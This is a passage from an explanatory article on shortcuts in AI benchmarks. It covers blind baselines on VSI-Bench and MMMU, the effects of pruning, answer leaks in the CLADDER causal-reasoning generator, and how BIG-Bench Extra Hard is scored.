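Models can answer some questions in both VSI-Bench and MMMU without seeing the visual input, but for different reasons. Over half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer "2", a pattern that is useless outside the test. On MMMU, Qwen2-7B learned almost nothing from some questions that helped it answer the rest, yet GPT-4o got half of the questions right without images, presumably from what it had learned in pretraining. Blind scores on MMMU also rise with the size of the language model, as we would expect if knowledge is responsible,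 while those on VSI-Bench stay flat.

Some questions have both problems. VSI-Bench asks for the longest dimension of household objects, and its dishwashers average 90 cm with a standard deviation of only 3 cm. A model could know the standard size of a dishwasher beforehand or learn it from the other questions. Subtracting the score before training, as in step 5, is meant to separate the two sources. In either case, the remedy is to ask about objects whose size varies, such as ceiling lights, which average 72 cm with a standard deviation of 56 cm.

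A difference of a few points between benchmarks means little, because the gain depends on the scoring rule. MMMU's gain is −0.7 points if we average probabilities, but 5.4 if we count correct choices. CV-Bench's gain is 13 points and would be about 18 if we counted answers that didn't name an option as wrong, but part of that larger gain would come from learning the answer format.

How the designer splits the questions also matters. VSI-Bench has several questions about each room, so a random split can put one in the training parts and another in the held-out part. Brown and colleagues ran a second audit with a random forest, a simple model that combines many decision trees. Its score fell from 43.0 to 38.8 when they kept all questions about a room in the same part. Qwen2-7B's gain fell only from 17.9 to 17.0, so most of what it learned applied across rooms.

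### What happens after pruning

Brown and colleagues pruned only VSI-Bench and MMMU. For VSI-Bench, they wrote filters by hand for each type of question and removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions. For MMMU, they used the automatic procedure to remove 100 of 900. The table gives scores before and after pruning. The gap is the score with images or video minus the score without them.

| Benchmark and model | With vision | Without | Gap | Gap after random removal |
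|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench, LLaVA-Video-7B | 36.7 → 31.3 | 25.9 → 20.3 | 10.8 → 11.0 | Not reported |
| VSI-Bench, same model trained on similar questions | 57.1 → 48.7 | 44.7 → 32.0 | 12.4 → 16.7 | 12.4 |
| MMMU, LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 49.4 → 47.9 | 42.8 → 40.4 | 6.7 → 7.5 | 6.7 |

Removing easily guessed questions is bound to lower the blind score, so the comparison with random removal is more informative. On VSI-Bench, pruning widened the trained model's gap by 4.3 points, while random removal didn't widen it. The automatic procedure removed the same share of questions and produced a gap of 14.1 to 14.7. On MMMU, the change was well within the range that random removal produced, which fits with the audit, which found no patterns there.

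The two VSI-Bench rows also show how a shortcut can be mistaken for better spatial judgment. Training on 10,000 questions from the same templates raised the original score by 20.4 points with video, but also by 18.8 points without it. On the pruned test, the gains were 17.4 and 11.7 points, so the gain without video was still two thirds of the gain with it. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that shortcuts remain and that they didn't repeat the audit on the pruned test.

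Pruning also changed what the test covers. It removed 324 of the 378 medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only five of the 217 easy ones. With 54 medium questions left, a model's accuracy on them has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Brown and colleagues therefore released the pruned version as a separate test and don't recommend it as a replacement.

The choice of auditor strongly affects which questions are removed. When Qwen2-7B and the random forest each selected 200 questions for removal, they agreed on only about 19, compared with about eight expected by chance. Replacing Qwen2-7B with another language model, LLaMA-3-8B, changed about 40% of the 1,000 highest-ranked questions. A pruned test may therefore be hard for the model that pruned it to guess but still easy for others. Auditing the pruned test with a different kind of model would help detect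 this.

### Shortcuts that a blind model can't find

A blind model can't detect a cue that depends on the part of the input it doesn't see. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. If the three labels are equally common, answering "entailment" whenever this happens is right about 96% of the time. The rule would fail if the premise were "the dog chased the man" and the hypothesis were "the man chased the dog". A hypothesis-only baseline would miss this shortcut because it can't compare the hypothesis with the premise.

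For the same reason, a text-only audit of an image benchmark misses cues in the pictures, such as the grass behind a cow. A blind model can also fail because it is too weak or has too few questions to learn from, so Brown and colleagues treat its score as a lower bound on what a stronger model could exploit.

### A generator that leaked its answers

Generating new questions for each test prevents a model from memorising them, but the program may put the same patterns into every set. CLADDER, released in 2023, is a program that writes yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. Each question describes a causal structure, usually gives some probabilities and asks, for example, whether a treatment makes an outcome more likely. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, examined its code and 9,866 newly generated questions, and found several leaks:

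- In one of the ten question types, called collider bias, the answer to "does X affect Y?" is always no, and the answer to "does X not affect Y?" is always yes. The program displays a correlation but doesn't use it to determine the answer.
- In many questions about a treatment's effect, comparing the first two probabilities nearly always gives the right answer, even when the question lists up to seven.
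- One of the causal structures rules out any effect of X on Y, so certain types of question about it always have the same answer.
- In the easy version, causes push in consistent directions across stories, so the story is often enough to predict the answer.

Comparing two probabilities is sometimes the correct method, but it fails when something else influences both the treatment and the outcome. Suppose a drug raises the recovery rate from 80% to 90% in mild cases and from 30% to 40% in severe ones. If 80% of the people who take it are severe cases, compared with 40% of those who don't, the overall recovery rates are 50% with the drug and 60% without, so a simple comparison would suggest that the drug does harm. A causal reasoning test needs plenty of questions like this to separate models that account for the other influence from models that only compare numbers.

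To measure the leaks, Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest on surface features such as the question's length, certain phrases and the first, second and last probabilities. It answered 87% of the questions correctly, including all those about collider bias, but did no better than chance on one type, deterministic counterfactuals.

They also fine-tuned four open language models on CLADDER's public data. Before training, the models got 52 to 64% of the new questions right. After 2,000 examples they all exceeded 80%, and after 16,000 they all exceeded 94%. The models range from 3 to 32 billion parameters but improved at about the same rate, which Clarke and colleagues take as a sign that the models were learning surface patterns. Some of the improvement could also come from memorisation. For one question type, the generator could produce only 74 distinct questions, many of which were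 probably in the public data.

Clarke and colleagues next removed information from the questions. Five leading models lost only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points without the description of the causal structure and background. They still scored 61 to 71% without the first probability, the second probability or all the probabilities, although the questions no longer contained enough information to calculate the answer.

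Clarke and colleagues expected scores of 50% in all three cases, but that is too strict when only one number is missing. If a question compares two probabilities drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and the remaining one is 0.9, the missing one is lower nine times out of ten. Guessing this way would be right 75% of the time on average. It can't explain scores above 50% when all the numbers are missing. Such scores suggest that the story or wording contains hints, but a model may use those hints only when it has nothing better to go on.

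They conclude that leading models most likely learned CLADDER's patterns from copies of its data in their training material, but two of their own results make this less convincing. First, the collider-bias leak is the simplest, yet GPT-5.6 Sol answered only 70% of those questions correctly with reasoning turned on, and GPT-5.2 answered 59%, although GPT-5.5 reached 95%. Second, on CounterBench, a similar test from other researchers, the random forest trained on CLADDER scored 79% and the fine-tuned open models scored 59 to 72%, while the commercial models all scored between 48 and 53%. As Clarke and colleagues acknowledge, the commercial models therefore don't seem to have learned the patterns that carry over between the two tests.

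The leaks are still reason enough not to treat a high CLADDER score as proof of causal reasoning. Jin and colleagues, who created CLADDER, warned in 2023 that language models might be far from reasoning reliably about causes. They also replaced the nouns with nonsense words and found almost no change in accuracy, but that check can't detect a leak in the numbers or in the form of the question. An earlier study by Pacchiardi and colleagues had rated CLADDER among the benchmarks least vulnerable to such shortcuts, which is another example of how much an audit's result depends on the auditor.

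Clarke and colleagues didn't repair the generator, and they doubt its patterns are easy to fix. But the collider-bias leak looks fixable by adding causal structures in which X does affect Y, so that the answer depends on the structure. For future tests, Clarke and colleagues suggest making generators more faithful to real systems or keeping the generator and its output private. If neither is done, researchers should compare language models with a simple model trained on the public data. For CLADDER, this would mean judging a score of 90% against the random forest's 87% instead of against chance.

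### Replacing the tasks

When a benchmark has shortcuts and models score near the maximum on it, its designers may prefer to write new tasks. By early 2025, the best models had passed 90% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 reasoning tasks. In one task, the model must identify the shape that a list of drawing commands produces. Each L command draws a straight line, so a model can recognise a triangle by counting three Ls without working out where the lines go. A designer could make this cue unreliable by drawing one side in two strokes, so that the triangle has four Ls.

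*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) replaces each of the 23 tasks with a harder one that tests a similar skill, for a total of 4,520 questions. The designers checked the tasks against reference models while making them harder. This can bias comparisons, because the final tasks are partly selected for their difficulty for those particular models. Pruning a test with a single auditor causes the same problem.

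In 2025, the best general-purpose model scored 9.8% and the best reasoning model 44.8%. These figures are harmonic means over the tasks, so a low score on any one task lowers them sharply. For example, scores of 90% and 10% on two tasks have an ordinary average of 50% but a harmonic mean of 18%.

*What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* (2026) gives newer results, in percent, for five open models. The last column is calculated from the two before it and excludes responses from which the scoring program couldn't extract an answer.

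| Model | Harmonic mean | Accuracy | No answer extracted | Accuracy on extracted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 3.1 | 7.9 | 42.9 | 13.8 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 8.7 | 20.3 | 4.3 | 21.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 5.5 | 17.2 | 34.9 | 26.4 |
| Skywork-OR1 32B | 5.3 | 20.2 | 49.6 | 40.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 4.0 | 19.1 | 58.3 | 45.8 |

Llama-3.3 70B and GPT-OSS 20B have almost the same accuracy, but when the program could extract an answer, GPT-OSS 20B was right more than twice as often. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the extracted answers may come from easier questions. Still, more than half of GPT-OSS 20B's responses count as wrong because the program found no answer in them, so its low score is a poor measure of its reasoning.

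A low score doesn't show that the new tasks are free of shortcuts either. *ReSyn* (2026) compares small models with a baseline that ignores the question and always gives the task's most common answer. An ordinary model with about 7 billion parameters scored below this baseline. Training on generated reasoning problems raised its score by about three points, or 27%, to 14.3%. That gain could come from learning which answers are common, so the designer should compare accuracy with the baseline on each task.

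Scores have since risen far beyond what a fixed answer could explain. Google reports 74.4% for Gemma 4 31B, an open model from April 2026, compared with 19.3% for the earlier Gemma 3 27B. These look like ordinary averages, since models in the table with accuracy near 19.3% have harmonic means below 9%, so the 74.4% shouldn't be compared with the 44.8% harmonic mean from 2025. Stronger models probably score higher still. When Gemma 4 came out, Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs its own tests of language models, scored it three points below another open model, Qwen3.5 27B, on its overall index.
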